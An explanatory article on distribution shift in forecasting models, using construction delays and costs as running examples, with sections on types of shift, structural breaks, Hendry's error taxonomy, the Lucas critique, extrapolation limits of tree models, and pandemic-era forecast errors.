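# Distribution shift in forecasting models after sudden disruptions

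## What is distribution shift, and what forms does it take?

A forecasting model uses patterns in past data to estimate an unknown quantity, such as next week's orders or the date a bridge will be finished. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. When France went into lockdown in March 2020, the typical error of its electricity-demand forecasts rose from about 1% to around 5% in the first few weeks, as Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) report in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*. The models had learned from years of ordinary days, and the lockdown changed how people used electricity.

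### Fitting a model to the past

To fit a model, an analyst gathers past cases. Each case pairs some inputs, written x, with the outcome that followed, written y. For a builder's merchant, x might be the distance to the supplier and y the number of days until the goods arrived. The analyst then picks a general form for the model, say

$$\text{days} = a + b \times \text{distance}$$

and a loss, which is a number that grows with the gap between the model's estimate and the true outcome. Fitting means searching for the values of a and b that make the average loss over the past cases as small as possible. If the search ends at a = 4 days and b = 1 day per 200 km, an order from 600 km away gets a forecast of 7 days. A neural network may have millions of adjustable numbers in place of a and b, but the principle is the same.

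The merchant wants good forecasts of future deliveries. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), distinguishes the "empirical risk", which is the average loss over the training cases, from the "risk", which is the loss to expect over all cases, including future ones. An analyst can compute only the empirical risk, so she minimises that and hopes the risk will fall too. This is reasonable if new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, meaning that each combination of x and y turns up about as often as before.

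*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) calls the last known data point the forecast origin and the length of time to forecast beyond it the horizon. A longer horizon gives the world more time to change before the outcome occurs.

In construction, the past cases are finished projects. "Historical project data" usually means a table with a row for each project, or for each activity within one. The columns give the planned and actual start and finish dates, the budget and final cost, the type of contract (fixed price, for instance, or repayment of the builder's costs), the location, and the main contractor and suppliers. A forecaster knows the plan, the contract, the location and usually the main firms when work begins, so these can serve as x. The actual dates and final cost are the y. The final cost of a three-year project that began in early 2020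 is not known until 2023, so even an up-to-date table describes conditions from some years ago. The table also leaves out a lot, and may have no column for how scarce steel was or how many other sites were competing for the same electricians.

### Measuring the error

Suppose a planner forecasts that three tasks will take 10, 20 and 40 days, and they take 8, 25 and 40. The errors, ignoring their sign, are 2, 5 and 0 days. Their average, about 2.3 days, is the mean absolute error. The mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, first divides each error by the true value:

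$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{|y_t|}$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast and $y_t$ the true value. The three tasks give 25%, 20% and 0%, so the MAPE is 15%.

MAPE has no units, so a firm can use it to compare forecasts for products that sell in tens and in thousands. *Error measures*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, describes its flaws. MAPE is undefined when actual demand is zero, and it is lopsided: a forecast of 10 against a demand of 8 counts as a 25% error, while a forecast of 8 against a demand of 10 counts as 20%. This lopsidedness is a nuisance in ordinary times, but it can mislead badly after an abrupt change. If the forecast is 100 units and demand halves to 50, the error is 100%; if demand doubles to 200, the error is only 50%, although the forecast missed by twice as many units. A collapse in demand therefore looks worse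 in MAPE than a surge. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a MAPE means little unless it is compared with the error of a simple benchmark. The simplest is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value.

The forecasts discussed so far are single numbers, but a forecast can also give probabilities. In an example from *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of the same textbook, the single-number forecast of demand is 500 units and past errors have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread) of 20. If the errors follow a bell curve, demand should fall between about 461 and 539 units 95% of the time. A project manager needs a range like this to decide how much spare time to build into a schedule.

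A forecast's range is calculated from past errors, so it assumes, as the central figure does, that the distribution will stay the same. According to the chapter, calculated ranges are often too narrow, partly because they leave out uncertainty about whether the environment will change. A forecast with probabilities shows uncertainty that a single number omits, but a disruption can make it overconfident as well as wrong.

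### Covariate, concept and label shift

The joint distribution, P(x, y), describes how often each combination of input and outcome occurs. Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, a study of models that predict students' answers, split it in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

P(x) is how often each input occurs. P(y|x) is the chance of each outcome given the input, which a forecasting model tries to estimate. Each type of shift is named for the part that changes.

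In **covariate shift**, the inputs, or covariates, change while P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a model uses wind speed to forecast how many hours a crane will stand idle. In its training data 5% of days were windy, but in a stormy winter 20% are. A given wind speed still stops the crane for as long as before, but the model may do badly because it had few windy days to learn from. The standard remedy is to refit the model after weighting each old case by how frequent its conditions are now, divided by how frequent they were in the training data. Each windy day then counts 20/5 = 4 times, and each calm day 80/95, or about 0.84 times. The analyst can do this before any new outcomes arrive, because the weights depend only on the inputs. But the method works only if the new conditions sometimes occurred in the past, since a wind speed with no precedent would need an infinite weight.

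**Concept shift** is a change in P(y|x) while the distribution of inputs stays the same. The merchant's model forecasts 7 days for an order from 600 km away. If a new customs check adds 10 days, the model still forecasts 7 for the same order from the same supplier, but the goods take 17. The order book contains no sign of the delay. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which every cat becomes a dog overnight and every dog a cat, while the pictures stay the same. Nobody could detect this change from the inputs alone.

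Lee and colleagues consider this perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because it changes the relation the model estimates. The main difficulty for tabular data, according to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), is that the old data may reveal little about the new relation. The merchant could have records of ten thousand deliveries, none of which passed through the customs check.

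In **label shift**, outcomes ("labels" in machine learning) become more or less frequent, while the inputs seen with each outcome stay the same. The textbook recommends this assumption where the outcome produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers, of whom 20 have quietly accepted a job elsewhere. Half of those 20 miss two shifts in a month, and so do 5% of the 980 who are staying. That makes 10 leavers among 59 absentees, so a model would estimate a 17% chance that an absentee is leaving. Then a rival opens nearby and 100 of the 1,000 workers accept jobs there, while leavers and stayers miss shifts at the same rates as before. The absentees are now 50 leavers and 45 stayers, so the true chance is 53%.

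P(y|x) has changed in this example too, so label shift and concept shift are not entirely separate. In practice, label shift is easier to repair, because once the firm knows how common leaving has become, it can recompute the 53% from what it already knew about how leavers and stayers behave.

Real disruptions seldom fit a single category. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to unrecorded variables that often influence both the inputs and the outcome. When such a variable changes, P(x), P(y), P(y|x) and P(x|y) can all change at once. For example, a pandemic changes both what the merchant's customers order and how long the goods take to arrive, but the merchant's data doesn't record it.

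Researchers also define the terms differently. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) counts any change in the joint distribution as concept drift, whereas Lee and colleagues reserve the term for a change in P(y|x). Even simple cases can be hard to classify. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists sensor replacement and recalibration as common sources of covariate shift. But if a new thermometer reads two degrees too high, a reading of 20°C corresponds to the weather that used to produce a reading of 18°C, so the relation between the model's input and the outcome has changed.

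### Breaks, drift and outliers

The speed of a change matters as much as which part of the distribution it affects. A break is an abrupt and lasting change in the process that generates the data. A regime is a period between breaks when that process is roughly stable. A location shift is a break that changes the average level of the quantity being forecast. For example, a depot's sales might drop from about 100 pallets a month to about 60 and stay there.

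Drift is slower than abrupt change. The framework for drift detection measures the difference by a change's width, the interval from its start to its completion; an abrupt change has a width of zero. *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of supply-chain forecasting, repeats an older classification that divides slow change into gradual and incremental drift. In gradual drift, old and new conditions coexist for a while, as when customers move one by one to a new product. In incremental drift, the conditions themselves change little by little. The classification also includes recurring changes, such as the seasons, which need not be new to a model trained on several years of data.

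Gradual drift can also do serious harm to a model's accuracy. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model that estimated the incidence of flu from internet searches. It did remarkably well in 2008, but by 2013 it was predicting double the true figure. In their own tests on gradual change, performance fell by an average of 20% between data from the training period and later data. That average may not hold for drift in general, because they deliberately chose datasets with large drops, and their tasks were things like sorting news headlines and predicting hospital readmissions. Drift does give a forecaster time to refit the model along the way or extend the trend, neither of which is possible before a sudden break.

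An outlier is a single odd value, after which the old process resumes. When a break first occurs, it looks exactly like an outlier. Say the depot's sales drop from 100 pallets to 60. The right forecast for next month is 100 if a lorry strike caused the drop and has ended, but 60 if a large customer has left for good. A forecaster who wrongly assumes a break will be 40 pallets out next month and can then correct the mistake, but one who wrongly assumes an outlier will be 40 pallets out every month until they drop the assumption.

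Official statisticians faced this problem in March 2020 when seasonally adjusting economic figures. Eurostat's *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) told national offices to treat the crisis month at least as a one-off outlier, and to reclassify it as a temporary change or a lasting shift in level once they had more observations. It added that treating the month as an outlier implicitly assumes an unchanged underlying trend, and that an office expecting a lasting effect could model a level shift at once. A single data point cannot show whether a change will last, so statisticians have to draw on outside knowledge.

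Whether a shift counts as lasting also depends on the forecast horizon. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) calls the lockdown fall in French and German electricity use a "non-persistent structural break". The first French lockdown lasted about eight weeks, from 17 March to 10 May. That is long enough to be a separate regime for someone forecasting tomorrow's load, but closer to an outlier for someone planning next year's fuel purchases.

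The age of a break matters too, and how much depends on the way a method uses history. *SynForecast* (2026) isolates this effect with artificial data. The experiment took sets of 300 monthly series, each 144 months long, and made a copy of each set that was identical except for one sudden shift in level. Three methods then forecast the last 18 months of both versions:

- Seasonal Naive, which repeats the value from the same month a year earlier, suffered only if the break fell within the last season before the forecast.
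- AutoETS, a smoothing method that fits the whole history, paid a small price for any break six or more months back. It coped with a break exactly six months back far better than the other two.
- NHITS, a neural network that sees only the latest 18 months, was almost immune to older breaks and did badly with breaks inside that window.

These breaks were clean, single steps in otherwise stable series, about the easiest kind to handle. A sufficiently recent break still affected every method.

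## Why does a model that fitted the past well fail after an abrupt change?

Suppose a contractor wants to forecast how many days late the steelwork on a new project will be, and that the delay always follows one rule:

$$y = 20 + 10x + 60(1-m)$$

Suppose a contractor forecasts a project's delay in days, y, from x, the number of long-lead items, which are parts such as large beams that take months to arrive. The delay also depends on material availability, m, which runs from 1 when steel is plentiful to 0 in a severe shortage. In all the contractor's past projects m was 1 and x was between 0 and 6, so shortages never added to the delay. A regression on those projects gives y = 20 + 10x and fits them perfectly. Then a steel mill closes and m falls to 0. A project with three long-lead items is now 110 days late, but the regression still predicts 50. Its forecasts for all other projects are also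 60 days too low.

### An influence that never varied

Recording m would not have prevented the contractor's bad forecast. With m as an extra input, the regression must estimate a and b in y = a + 10x + bm. Since m was 1 in every past project, any a and b that add up to 20 fit perfectly. The true values are a = 80 and b = −60, but a = 20 and b = 0 fit just as well. So do a = −40 and b = 60, which would mean a shortage speeds up the work. Most software drops an input that never varies, which amounts to setting b = 0.

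*Haavelmo's Epistemology for an Inexact Science* (Boumans, 2014) discusses the economist Trygve Haavelmo's distinction between a factor's potential and factual influence. Potential influence is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed. Factual influence is how much the factor contributed to the variation in a particular set of data. Material availability had a potential influence of 60 days and a factual influence of zero. A contractor who can only observe, and cannot create a shortage to see what happens, has no way to measure the potential influence from the factual influence.

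Whether the mill closure counts as concept shift or covariate shift depends on which inputs the contractor has recorded. If the only input is x, it is concept shift, because three items used to correspond to 50 days and now correspond to 110. If the inputs are x and m, it is covariate shift, because only m has changed and the relation between inputs and outcome has not. Reddy and colleagues describe a general version, in which the distribution of inputs and outcomes stays fixed for any given value of an unrecorded variable. This stability can't be seen in the recorded data, and the problem is worse if the unrecorded variable also influences the recorded inputs (hidden confounding).

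Reclassifying the problem as covariate shift doesn't let the contractor solve it by reweighting, because no past project had m = 0. Adding an input that is 0 before the break and 1 after it can turn almost any concept shift into covariate shift, but that input would not have helped anyone forecast the break. Reclassifying is useful if it leads the contractor to a measurable variable that has already changed somewhere, perhaps in another country or an earlier decade.

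### Shifts in the mean

The mill closure is a location shift, because it moves the average delay. In the late 1990s the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry argued that location shifts cause most forecast failures, meaning forecasts much worse than the model's past accuracy suggested. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, supports the argument with a taxonomy that splits a forecast error into eight parts.

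The taxonomy is easiest to follow for a model that forecasts a series from its own past. Say the contractor finishes projects every month, with three long-lead items on average, so the delay averages 50 days. Months with many such items tend to follow one another, and about half of any departure from the average carries over:

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = 50 + 0.5\,(y_t - 50)$$

The table lists Hendry's eight parts, with an invented example of each.

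| Source of error | Example | Does it bias forecasts in one direction? |
|---|---|---|
| The mean changes | The average delay rises from 50 to 110 days | Yes |
| The dynamics change | The carry-over rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | No |
| The model has the wrong form for the mean | It has no constant term | Yes, but a freely fitted constant prevents it |
| The model has the wrong form for the dynamics | It ignores the delay two months ago | No |
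| The estimate of the mean is off | A short record gives 53 instead of 50 | Not on average across samples |
| The estimate of the dynamics is off | The fit gives 0.45 instead of 0.5 | No |
| The starting value is wrong | A clerk enters this month's delay as 70 instead of 50 | Yes, until someone corrects it |
| New shocks arrive | A storm stops work next month | No |

Errors in the dynamics make forecasts less accurate but don't bias them, because each error is multiplied by the gap between the latest value and the mean, which is positive about as often as it is negative. Suppose the mean delay stays at 50 days but the carry-over rises from 0.5 to 0.8. After a month with a 60-day delay, the model forecasts 55 days when it should forecast 58. After a month with a 40-day delay, it forecasts 45 when it should forecast 42. These errors cancel out over time, whereas a change in the mean biases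 every forecast in the same direction until someone refits or corrects the model.

The coefficient on x can also change. Suppose each long-lead item comes to add 15 days instead of 10, while the constant falls from 20 to 5. A typical project, with three items, still takes 50 days longer than planned, but the old model predicts 15 days too few for a project with six items and 15 too many for a project with none. If the coefficient increases to 15 and the constant stays at 20, the average delay rises to 65 days, so the change in the coefficient also causes a location shift.

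Changes that do not alter the mean can be hard to detect. Hendry simulated 1,000 samples of 120 observations from a system of two variables that fluctuated around zero. Halfway through each sample, three of the four coefficients linking the variables to their previous values changed sign. Even with the most favourable break date, the tests detected the change in fewer than a quarter of the samples.

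The theory is about average errors over many forecasts. In the example above, a contractor whose only project has six long-lead items will still be 15 days short, even if someone else's error cancels it in the average. The evidence that real failures come from shifts in the mean is also partly indirect. Hendry infers that such shifts must be common because forecasts fail regularly and the other sources of error rarely cause systematic failure. Hendry (2000), in *A General Forecast-error Taxonomy*, reaches the same conclusion without assuming a particular type of model.

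Hendry and Mizon (2012) note that almost none of the structural models used by central banks and other agencies forecast the financial crisis and the recession that followed, and they find that UK output from 2008 to 2011 is consistent with their account. The Economics Observatory cites official UK productivity forecasts, which were systematically wrong, as another example. It adds that a change in a long-run trend causes the same kind of forecast errors as a change in the mean, because models keep forecasting the old trend.

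### Why the latest value can beat a good model

The next table follows the contractor through the start of the shortage, with x fixed at 3 and no random variation. All figures are days of delay.

| Month | Actual | Regression on x | Carry-over model | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| First month | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Second month | 110 | 50 | 80 | 110 |
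| Third month | 110 | 50 | 80 | 110 |

All three methods miss the first month of the shortage by 60 days. After that, the naive forecast, which repeats the latest value, is exactly right. The regression never recovers, although it includes the true effect of long-lead items. The carry-over model responds to the first bad month, but its constant still comes from the old regime and pulls each forecast halfway back to 50 days. Its forecasts get worse further ahead. After the first month of the shortage, it predicts 80, 65 and 57.5 days for the next three months.

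Lagged inputs still reflect conditions from before the change, and longer averages do so for longer. If the model's input were the average delay over the past twelve months, it would rise by only 5 days with each month of shortage, reaching 80 days after six months and 110 after a full year.

Hendry derives a similar result for series that grow over time, where the equivalent naive forecast is that the next change will equal the last one. Just after a location shift, this forecast can beat the model that generated the data before the shift, because the latest observation already reflects the new mean and the model's constants do not. Understanding causes therefore doesn't guarantee robust forecasts. Last month's delay predicts this month's better than the model does, even though it doesn't cause it. Hendry concludes that nobody can prove that causal inputs forecast better than non-causal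 ones unless the model matches the process that will generate the future data.

Suppose each month's delay also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 5 days. The naive forecast carries over last month's random variation and misses next month's, so its typical error is about 7 days instead of 5. If x is constant, the naive forecast is more accurate than the old model only when the mean has shifted by more than 5 days. It is also less accurate if the shortage ends after a month.

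Hendry cites a study of the Norwegian central bank's forecasting model. Over a single twelve-quarter horizon, the bank's model did well, helped by having the true future values of its outside inputs, and the "same change as last time" method did worst. When the researchers split the same period into three four-quarter stretches, so that more of the forecasts started after a break, the "same change" method came first more often than any other.

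A forecaster can also combine the two approaches by adding the latest error to the model's next forecast, which econometricians call an intercept correction. After the first month of the shortage, the contractor would add 60 days to every forecast from the regression. If the next month's projects have five long-lead items, the corrected forecast is 130 days, which is right, while the naive forecast is still 110. The regression was wrong only about the level, so the correction adjusts the level and keeps the estimated effect of x.

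### Inputs outside the range seen in training

Now suppose steel stays plentiful, but the contractor wins a project with ten long-lead items, when no past project had more than six. By the rule, the delay will be 120 days. The regression also forecasts 120 because it extends its straight line, but a decision tree forecasts about 80.

A decision tree sorts past projects into small groups of similar projects through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "are there more than three long-lead items?" Its forecast for a new project is the average outcome in the matching group. A project with ten long-lead items falls into the same group as past projects with six, which were delayed by 80 days. A project with a hundred would fall into that group too and get the same forecast.

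A random forest averages the forecasts of many trees, and this doesn't remove the limit. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, give a short proof. Each forecast is a weighted average of the training outcomes:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

A random forest forecasts by averaging past outcomes, so its forecast can't be higher than the largest of them or lower than the smallest. Researchers ran into this problem when forecasting corn yields in Iowa, where a random forest's error for 2015 was slightly more than 10% higher than a linear regression's. They suggest two reasons. In some years the weather was hotter and drier than anything in the training data, and yields had been rising for decades, while a forest could never forecast a record crop. The 10% figure doesn't show how much each contributed to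 the error.

They propose fitting a regression first and then training a forest on its residuals. They tested this hybrid on 1,030 concrete samples. In some tests, they trained it on mixes with a low ratio of cement to water and predicted the strength of mixes with a high ratio. The hybrid did far better than an ordinary forest whenever the test samples lay outside the training range. In the contractor's case, the regression would predict the 120 days and the forest's correction would be zero.

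Other experiments with artificial data had similar results. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) used a linear rule with three inputs. In training, the inputs were all between 0 and 1 and the outcomes reached about 6. In the hardest test, the inputs ran from 1.3 to 2 and the outcomes from about 8 to 12. The standard tree's forecasts stayed within the range of the training outcomes. A modified tree had a much lower error, and its uncertainty widened as the inputs moved further from the training range. *Progression* (2024) tested rules of several shapes, and an ordinary random forest did worst in every scenario. A version that fits straight lines within the forest did much better.

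Newer methods share some of this weakness. TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on many artificial tables, makes forecasts that stay within or close to the range of past values. *From Tables to Time* (2025), a study that adapts TabPFN to time series, attributes this to how the network was trained. The developers split the rows of each artificial table at random into known and hidden rows, so the hidden outcomes usually fell within the range of the known ones. As a result, training did little to teach the network how to continue a trend.

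The regression succeeds in the contractor's example because the true relationship is a straight line. If the site's only crane were fully booked at six items and each further item added 25 days, the true delay would be 180 days. The regression would then underestimate it by 60 days and the tree by 100. If the contractor instead brought in a second crew for any project with more than six items, the delay might stay at 80 days, and the tree would be right. Projects with six items or fewer can't show which of these will happen, so someone has to know about the crane or the crew.

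### When people respond to the change

The delay of 10 days per long-lead item also depends on how early site managers order, a habit they formed when steel was plentiful. If they come to expect a long shortage, they may order sooner, so that each item adds only 4 days. A three-item project would then be 92 days late, and a forecast of 110 days, which had been corrected for the shortage, would be 18 days too high.

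In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas made a general argument now known as the Lucas critique. An economic model's coefficients summarise decisions that people base partly on their expectations. A new policy changes what people should expect, so it will also change the coefficients. A model fitted under the old policy therefore cannot be used to predict the effects of the new one.

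Lucas's best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. In his model, a supplier who sees the price of his own goods rise can't tell whether demand for them has grown or all prices are going up. He produces more only when prices rise by more than he expected:

$$\text{extra output} = k \times (\text{actual inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

Suppose people expect 2% inflation for years, and actual inflation varies around that. The data will show a stable relation in which a year of 4% inflation brings extra output of 2k. But the extra output falls to zero once people expect 4%, so a government would be wrong to conclude that permanent inflation of 4% would raise output permanently. The old data don't show the effect of a change in expectations because expected inflation never varied in them, just as material availability never varied in the contractor's data.

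Lucas wrote that his conclusion was of "only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting. Forecasters already adjusted their models as they went along. If recent forecasts had all been too high, for example, they lowered the constant by the average error. Lucas credited this practice with making the forecasts issued with the Wharton model, a large model of the US economy, better than those from its published equations. But he warned that some policies, such as a tax surcharge announced as temporary, change behaviour at once.

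Hendry goes further and argues that the critique does not explain forecast failure. In his view, most of the coefficients that describe people's reactions can change without moving the mean, and such changes are hard to detect and do little harm to forecasts. He also cites a lack of evidence that the critique matters in practice, though he concedes that this may be because the changes are so hard to detect. Still, both economists hold that a good forecasting record does not prove that a model can predict the effects of a policy. In Hendry's simulation, undetected changes can give a policy's estimated effect the wrong sign.

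For a contractor in a shortage, the Lucas critique mainly explains a second round of forecast errors. When a mill closes, the mean shifts at once and causes the first errors. More follow over the next few months as managers, suppliers and clients change their behaviour in response. The critique matters most if the contractor uses the model to choose a policy, such as a penalty for late orders, because the policy is meant to change the behaviour that the model's coefficients describe.

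### When more data from the old regime help

More records of the same kind can't show the effect of a shortage. If m equalled 1 in all of a hundred past projects, adding ten thousand more with m = 1 would leave the regression with the same set of equally good solutions. Slight variation in m helps little. Suppose m had a standard deviation of 0.01 and individual delays had a standard deviation of 5 days. A hundred projects would then give an estimate of the 60-day effect with a standard error of about 50 days, and reducing that error to 5 days would take ten thousand projects. Comparing ten projects from an actual shortage with the original hundred would reduce it to less than 2 days.

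More training data does little to help models extrapolate. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built tables from exact calculations, such as a price after discount and tax, and tested whether models could give the right answer to the nearest whole number. In one version they held back the rows with the largest answers, nearly all of which were larger than any in training. When they increased the table size from 32 rows to 2,048, the accuracy of a recent version of TabPFN rose from 16% to 62% on randomly chosen rows, but only from 3% to 8% on the held-back ones. A method that searches for a formula got 76% of the held-back answers right with 102 training rows, so the training data usually contained enough information to find the rule.

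The test is strict, since a forecast that misses by one unit counts as wrong, and TabPFN did follow the general trend of the larger answers. But the rules never changed and the data had no noise, so the conditions were about as favorable as possible.

After an abrupt change, training on old data can make a model's forecasts worse. Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* that the performance of an idealised model that reproduces its training distribution perfectly gets worse as the share of training data from a different distribution grows. Their analysis of how far back to look shows why a forecaster might still use some old data. An estimate from a short window has little bias but a lot of random error, and a longer window reduces the random error but adds bias.

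Whether adding old projects improves the estimate depends on the size of the shift. Suppose the contractor has four projects from the shortage, all with three long-lead items, and individual delays vary with a standard deviation of 10 days. The average of the four has a typical error of 5 days. Adding four old projects reduces the random error to 3.5 days but lowers the average from about 110 days to about 80. If the shortage had added only 2 days instead of 60, the old projects would have biased the average by 1 day, and the total error would have fallen to about 3.7 days.

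Old data also help estimate whatever the break left unchanged. As long as managers haven't changed how they order, each long-lead item still adds 10 days during the shortage, and the contractor has years of evidence for that figure. A few new projects are then enough to estimate the new constant of 80. The proof by Baby and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a model that pools old and new cases.

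Some old data come from a different regime. Lucas remarked that the forecasters of his day rarely used figures from before 1947, although annual series back to 1929 were readily available and extreme values are especially informative about a fixed relation. The years from 1929 to 1946 included the Great Depression and a world war. A contractor with records from an earlier steel shortage could likewise use a handful of those projects to learn what m does, provided that the industry still responds to a shortage in the same way.

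## What did the pandemic-era shocks do to forecasts of construction cost and time?

The median delay on large construction projects rose from about 100 days for those completed before the pandemic to more than 200 days for pandemic-era projects, according to nPlan's *Double trouble* (2022), a press release based on more than half a million construction schedules. nPlan sells machine-learning forecasts based on such schedules, so it has an interest in builders worrying about delays.

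These figures measure how late projects finished, not how wrong any model was, but they show the size of the shift that a model would have had to anticipate. If a planner had learned from the older projects to add 100 days to every planned finish date, at least half of the pandemic-era projects would still have finished more than 100 days after the corrected date. Part of the increase could come from a different mix of projects, since a larger share of big, slow ones would raise the median even if conditions had stayed the same.

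Delays were common before the pandemic too. Across both periods, about 85% of the projects finished late and 13% were at least a year late. nPlan also found that 45% of activities involving structural steel took longer than planned. But its chief executive said steel had been delaying projects long before 2020, so the 45% figure doesn't measure the effect of the pandemic shortages.

Construction costs also jumped. The US national index of highway construction costs took 18 years to double, from early 2003 to spring 2021, then rose by almost 50% in the next 27 months, according to Eno Transportation Weekly's *Highway Construction Costs Stayed Stable in Final Quarter of 2025*. Its growth rate went from about 4% a year to about 19%. A forecast that extended the old trend from spring 2021 would have put the index at 2.2 in summer 2023, about a quarter below the actual value of just over 3.0.

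Prices did not fall back afterwards. The index averaged 2.1 in 2021, 3.0 in 2023 and 3.2 in 2024, according to BTS, the US transport department's statistics bureau. The $74.4 billion that Congress authorised for highway construction in 2023 therefore paid for only about $50.8 billion of work at 2021 prices.

### How far cost forecasts missed

Aydinli (2024), in *Impact of unexpected conditions on construction cost forecasting performance*, tested the same models in a calm period and a turbulent one. The calm period was 2017–2020, and the turbulent one, 2020–2023, included the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. The data were monthly construction cost indices for nine European economies. Each of the four models forecast an index from its own past values:

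- Holt–Winters smooths the level, trend and seasonal pattern of a series and extends them.
- ARIMA combines recent values with recent forecast errors.
- The long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit are neural networks that carry a memory along the series.

Forecast errors were significantly larger in the turbulent period than in the calm one at horizons of 24 and 36 months, but few of the differences were significant at 12 months, according to results summarised in *Forecasting Office Building Price Indices in Germany Using Regularized VARX Models* (Passek and Nübel, 2025). At the two longer horizons, the neural networks, especially the LSTM, often beat the two statistical models. No model was best in every country, and at 12 months the models that led in the calm period rarely led in the turbulent one.

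A change in trend would explain why the forecast horizon mattered so much. If costs had been rising by 3% a year and began rising by 10%, a forecast that extended the old trend would be about 6% too low after one year and 18% too low after three. Aydinli warns that the nine economies were mostly developed countries with low inflation, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

Passek and Nübel's own forecasts give a better sense of how large the errors could be. They forecast 35 German price indices for the trades involved in building offices, such as roofing, drywall and concrete work. Their test covers the 20 quarters from mid-2020 to mid-2025, so it crosses the break. They compared two types of model:

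- Small models each combined one trade's prices with GDP, consumer prices and an interest rate. Their median MAPE was about 20%, and the errors ranged from 7% for scaffolding to 30% for insulation and fire protection.
- Large models forecast many trades together, with a penalty that shrinks weak coefficients towards zero. Their median MAPE was about 10%, and they beat the small models for 34 of the 35 indices.

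The 10% error makes the large models look too accurate. Passek and Nübel fitted 42 versions of the large model and kept, for each index, the version with the lowest error on the same 20 quarters. Nobody could have known in 2020 which version to keep. For wallpapering, the chosen version had an average error of only 0.9% over five years of upheaval, probably largely because of this selection. The large models also had an input that marked quarters with exceptional price changes, which a forecaster in 2020 could not have known in advance. The small models had neither advantage, so their 20% error is probably closer to what someone could have achieved at the time.

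A forecast's start date can matter as much as the model. In *Improving Cost Estimation and Budget Planning*, Liu, Kwigizile and colleagues (2024) forecast Michigan's highway cost index with a vector error correction model (VECM). This type of model assumes that certain series, such as construction costs and concrete prices, have a stable long-run relation and move back towards it after drifting apart. The team made seven six-quarter forecasts, starting each one a quarter later than the last and refitting the model on the data up to that point.

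The first forecast, from the start of 2021, had a MAPE of 8.9%. The next three had errors below 4%, probably because the training data by then included some of the price surge. The forecast from spring 2022 had an error of 11.0%. An agency that had tested the model only on the forecast from late 2021 would have expected an error of about 3%, but the error two quarters later was more than three times as large. Even these errors are somewhat favourable to the model, because Liu and colleagues chose a six-quarter horizon after finding that longer horizons did worse.

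In *A Granular Framework for Construction Material Price Forecasting* (2025), Lyu, Yin and colleagues report much smaller errors for US building materials. Their LSTM had a median MAPE of 2.3% for wood, plastic and composite products. But they tested it on prices from early 2023 to mid-2025, after the pandemic shock, which they date from late 2020 to early 2022. The model had therefore already trained on the shock, so the test can't show how accurately it would have forecast prices during one it had not seen.

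Their ranking of models isn't a fair comparison either. They updated the LSTM after every quarter of the test, so it forecast only one quarter ahead. ARIMA also forecast one quarter at a time and missed by 6.5%. The VECM and Chronos-Bolt, a neural network already trained on many other series, forecast all ten quarters at once, and their best versions missed by more than 20%. Some of that gap must come from the longer horizon. The research is also part of developing Quotr, a commercial platform that employs several of the researchers.

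### Ranges that became too narrow

A break can make a forecast's range wrong even if the central figure is right. *Quantifying the Impact of COVID-19 on the Transportation Construction Industry* (2024) analyses US material prices with a regime-switching model, which assumes that prices move between a few hidden states, such as calm and volatile, each with its own average and spread. The model estimates how likely each state was at each date and how often prices switch between them. The study found that the pandemic had a lasting effect on price volatility.

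Suppose the standard deviation of monthly price changes rises from 1% to 3%. A range of plus or minus 2%, which used to contain about 95% of the changes, now contains only about half. A contractor who still uses that range to set a reserve will run out of money far more often than expected.

The study also found that lockdown strictness, the amount of government economic support and the number of confirmed cases were leading indicators of material prices, meaning their past values helped predict later prices. These indicators help explain what happened during the pandemic and may be useful in the next one, but they would not have helped forecasters in 2019 because all three, like material availability in the contractor's records, had never varied.

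### Labour or materials?

Builders were short of both workers and materials, and most of the evidence doesn't separate the effects of the two shortages. The German indices, for example, measure the prices firms charge for construction work, which cover both wages and materials.

Liu and colleagues tested separately whether the past values of each of 24 economic series improved predictions of Michigan's cost index beyond what the index's own past could provide. Despite its name, this Granger causality test shows only that one series helps to predict another. Three measures of steel prices helped at every lag from one to four quarters, concrete prices at lags of two to four quarters, and asphalt prices at lags of one and two quarters.

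Neither average hourly earnings in construction nor average weekly hours helped at any lag. Unemployment among construction workers passed the usual 5% threshold only at a lag of three quarters. This one result means little, because testing 24 series at four lags took 96 tests, and about five would pass by chance even if none of the series had any predictive value.

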